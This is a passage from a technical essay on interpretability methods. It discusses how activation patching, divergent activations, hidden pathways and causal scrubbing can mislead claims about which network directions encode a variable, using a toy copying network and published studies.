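Researchers can also prefer the simpler explanation. A preference for simple maps excludes the nonlinear ones that can fit any algorithm, and a preference for simple algorithms excludes variables that do nothing. The first preference can also exclude the correct explanation when a network stores something nonlinearly. Simplicity doesn't help to choose among the passing directions of the copying network, since every map is a single direction and the algorithm is always the same. Counting nonzero coordinates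 would favour *e*₃ on the network's own axes, but it would favour (1, 1, 0)/√2 over *e*₃ on the rotated axes that Makelov and colleagues use, where (1, 1, 0)/√2 has one nonzero coordinate and *e*₃ has two.

### Activations the network never produces

A patch is supposed to reveal how a network normally works, so one might require it to produce only states the network normally reaches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a patched activation divergent if real inputs of the intended class never produce it.

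Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually leave almost any set of normal activations. Suppose the activations fill a disc of radius *r*. If we take the first coordinate from a point at the right edge and the second from a point at the top, the result lies *r*√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The only shapes that avoid this are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured divergence for three common interventions: adding the difference between two class averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than normal ones differ from each other.

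Patching can produce activations that the model never produces on its own, but this does not necessarily invalidate the method, because some of these differences are harmless. For example, a change in the null space of the next weight matrix has no effect on that matrix's output. Or suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, while its size normally varies with some other variable. A patch can then combine a size and a value of the other variable that never normally occur together, and the output will be the same as if they matched.

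Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it misleads us about the network's normal mechanism. This can happen through a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the behaviour after the intervention. In their example, an activation with four entries feeds three units,

$$u_1=\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),$$
$$u_2=\text{ReLU}(h_2-0.5),\qquad u_3=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

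and the network answers "class A" if their sum is above 0. There are two normal activations for class A and two for class B. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a class B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
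| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B activation, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, and neither patched activation occurs normally. In the first, the whole sum comes from the third unit, which is 0 on every normal input, and Grant and colleagues say the patch works only by activating this hidden pathway. In the second, however, the three units take exactly the values they have for a normal class A input, so the rest of the network behaves as usual. The same vector therefore causes a pernicious divergence on one input and a harmless one on another.

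As a safeguard, they suggest moving the patched activation back to the nearest weighted average of normal class A activations. In this example, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the network doesn't assign this point to class A either, even though it is the average of the two class A activations. The result may show only that an average of normal activations doesn't have to behave like a normal activation.

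A patch can also affect the network only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the first patch, the network answers A if this number is below 0.75 and C if it is above. On normal inputs, the network answers C only when the number exceeds 1.25. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from divergent activations depends on the claim being tested. To show that a direction has no effect, a researcher has to move activations along it, even if the resulting activations are divergent. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

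### The same demand in the copying network

Wu and colleagues call the set of activations that inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. In the copying network, it is the line of points (*x*, 0, *x*). Patches in this network can leave that line, although Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay on the submanifold "by construction". Each copied value comes from a real input, but there may be no input that produces it together with the rest of the layer. Here are three directions that pass the patching test, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

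| Direction | Patched activation | Distance from the line | Nearest normal activation | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 2.83 | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.45 | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 0 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The requirement rules out both directions that Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues argue about. Only (1, 0, 1)/√2 meets it, and neither group proposes that the network stores *X* along that direction.

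Relaxing the demand doesn't settle the dispute. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 stays closer to the line, but the patch along *e*₃ keeps more of its effect when we move the result back to the line. Both comparisons depend on how we scale the units, although scaling doesn't change whether a patched activation lies on the line. If we double the first unit's activation, which changes nothing else because its outgoing weight is 0, the outputs in the last column become 1.8 for *e*₃ and 2.6 for (1, 1, 0)/√2. Doubling the second unit's activation and halving its outgoing weight puts the *e*₃ patch closer to the line than the (1, 1, 0)/√2 patch.

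The idea of a hidden pathway has the same difficulty. If only units count, the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 activates a hidden pathway and the patch along *e*₃ doesn't. But Grant and colleagues also count directions, and by that definition the *e*₃ patch activates one too. The difference between the first and third units is 0 on every input, but the patch changes it to −4, and moving an activation along the direction of this difference changes the output.

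Patching along (1, 0, 1)/√2 meets the demand, but it does exactly what running the network on 5 does, because (5, 0, 5) is the complete hidden activation for that input. The patch would work with any output weights that let the network copy its input, so we learn nothing from its success about how the output layer computes the answer. In general, if a patch replaces everything the later layers depend on with a state that some real input produces, those layers give their usual answer to that input, and we have tested only the network's ordinary behaviour. Patching one position in a transformer can avoid this, since the other positions keep their base values, but the model's overall state may then again be one that no input produces.

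### Do unusual activations reveal the wrong mechanism?

In a real model we usually don't know which patches work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore built models in which they did know. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

$$a=\text{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b),$$

where *x* is the input to an MLP, *u* is a chosen direction, and *b* is slightly higher than *u*·*x* ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, but a patch can activate it and so push the model towards an answer. In other versions, the extra signal goes into neurons that the model already has. To find out whether a successful patch depended on the added pathways, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

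Liu and Chen tested several warning signs that a patch succeeds through an added pathway, using two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. Each sign's score is the probability that it ranks a success through an added pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The distance from the patched activation to the nearest normal one scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on either task. On pronouns, then, the misleading patches tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that the added pathways let a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation alter the decision, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

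Their own test looks at later layers instead. It reruns the patched model while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The test scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. That result is partly due to the test's design, since for some pathways it switches off the units that Liu and Chen had added. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score was between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Variants that also account for combinations did better in some models, but none was reliable.

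DAS readily found the added pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range, they supplied more than half of the answer's lead in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the main directions that carry the genuine signal, it still sometimes succeeded, and almost all of those successes relied on the added pathways even with the penalty.

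These experiments don't show how often such pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from the strongest one or four directions of variation and from the direction it had found before. About 30% of its successes on verb number then relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers may compensate while the test holds neurons in range, which can exaggerate the dependence. The low figures elsewhere are only limited evidence that such pathways are rare, because the check can miss them. In the models with added pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the misleading successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations.

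Grant and colleagues tried to prevent divergence during the search. They added a penalty to DAS for the distance between the patched activation and the average of normal activations that have the intended variable values. In the copying network, this penalty would select (1, 0, 1)/√2. In the price comparison task with a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

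They also trained maps with the penalty alone, without training on the network's answers, in a small synthetic network with ten classes. They learned each map on one group of classes and tested it on the others. Maps trained with the penalty transferred better than maps trained on the answers, and divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This is some evidence that staying close to normal activations helps an explanation generalise, though only in an artificial task.

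### Three criteria that disagree

If no single test is enough, we might look for a better definition of a correct explanation. Jenner and colleagues compare three definitions that researchers use, all of which require matching the parts of an algorithm to parts of a network.

Interchange interventions compare only the final outputs. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaces a part's inputs only with others that give the algorithm's variables the same values. It then checks that the network's output stays the same on average, as it should if the explanation is right. To test whether an abstraction is locally consistent, we check one step at a time. We translate the values that a part of the network reads into values of the algorithm's variables, apply the algorithm's rule, and check that the result matches the translation of what that part computes.

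| Proposed explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes invented steps that never affect the output | Accept | Accepts | Rejects |
| Describes only one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Reject | Rejects | Often accepts |
| Says that every part matters and merely stores its inputs | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |

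Causal scrubbing accepts the last explanation because an algorithm that stores everything leaves no replacement that shouldn't matter, so the test changes nothing.

Full causal abstraction compares all the variables, not just the output, after every intervention, and it rejects all three explanations. Any explanation it accepts also passes the interchange test and the local one. But causal scrubbing may reject such an explanation, because it gives each path through the network its own copy of any shared part. This lets it mix more inputs in one run than interventions on the original network can, and the explanation may fail on the resulting activations. Jenner and colleagues think that passing one test guarantees passing another only in the two cases above, though they haven't written out a counterexample for every other pair.

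Jenner doubts that the strictest criterion, accepting only explanations that pass every test, is always best. Testing the effects of interventions on the whole network makes sense for someone who plans to edit activations, but nobody knows which kind of strictness helps to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. If we care only about what the network does on real inputs, it isn't clear that an explanation has to include the second of two identical circuits.

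The comparison also takes the division of the network into parts as given. In the comments on the post, a defender of causal scrubbing argues that attention heads needn't be the right units, and that researchers often split a head's output into subspaces. Jenner replies that if we allow every rewriting of the network, such as describing the copying network as *x* − *x* + *x*, a hypothesis no longer makes a precise claim about the original computation.

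### Wording the claim

Suppose a researcher patches *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the copying network, gets an IIA of 1 and writes that "the network represents *X* in direction *v*". "Represents" implies that the network uses this direction to produce its normal output, but the experiment shows only what happens when the researcher changes the activation along it. "In direction *v*" suggests that the test singled out this direction, which it didn't. The sentence also doesn't say which complement the patch kept fixed, and a different complement would have made it a different intervention.

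For a language model, the claim should also give the layer and position, the kinds of prompt, the IIA on new examples, and the score that the same search reached on an untrained network or for an absurd algorithm. The copying network needs fewer qualifications, because we can calculate the result for every input. The evidence supports this statement:

For every pair of inputs, if we replace the component along *v* of the first input's hidden activation with its value from the second input and keep the perpendicular part, the network outputs the second input. If the two inputs differ, the network never produces the patched activation without patching. Infinitely many other directions, including *e*₃, pass the same test.
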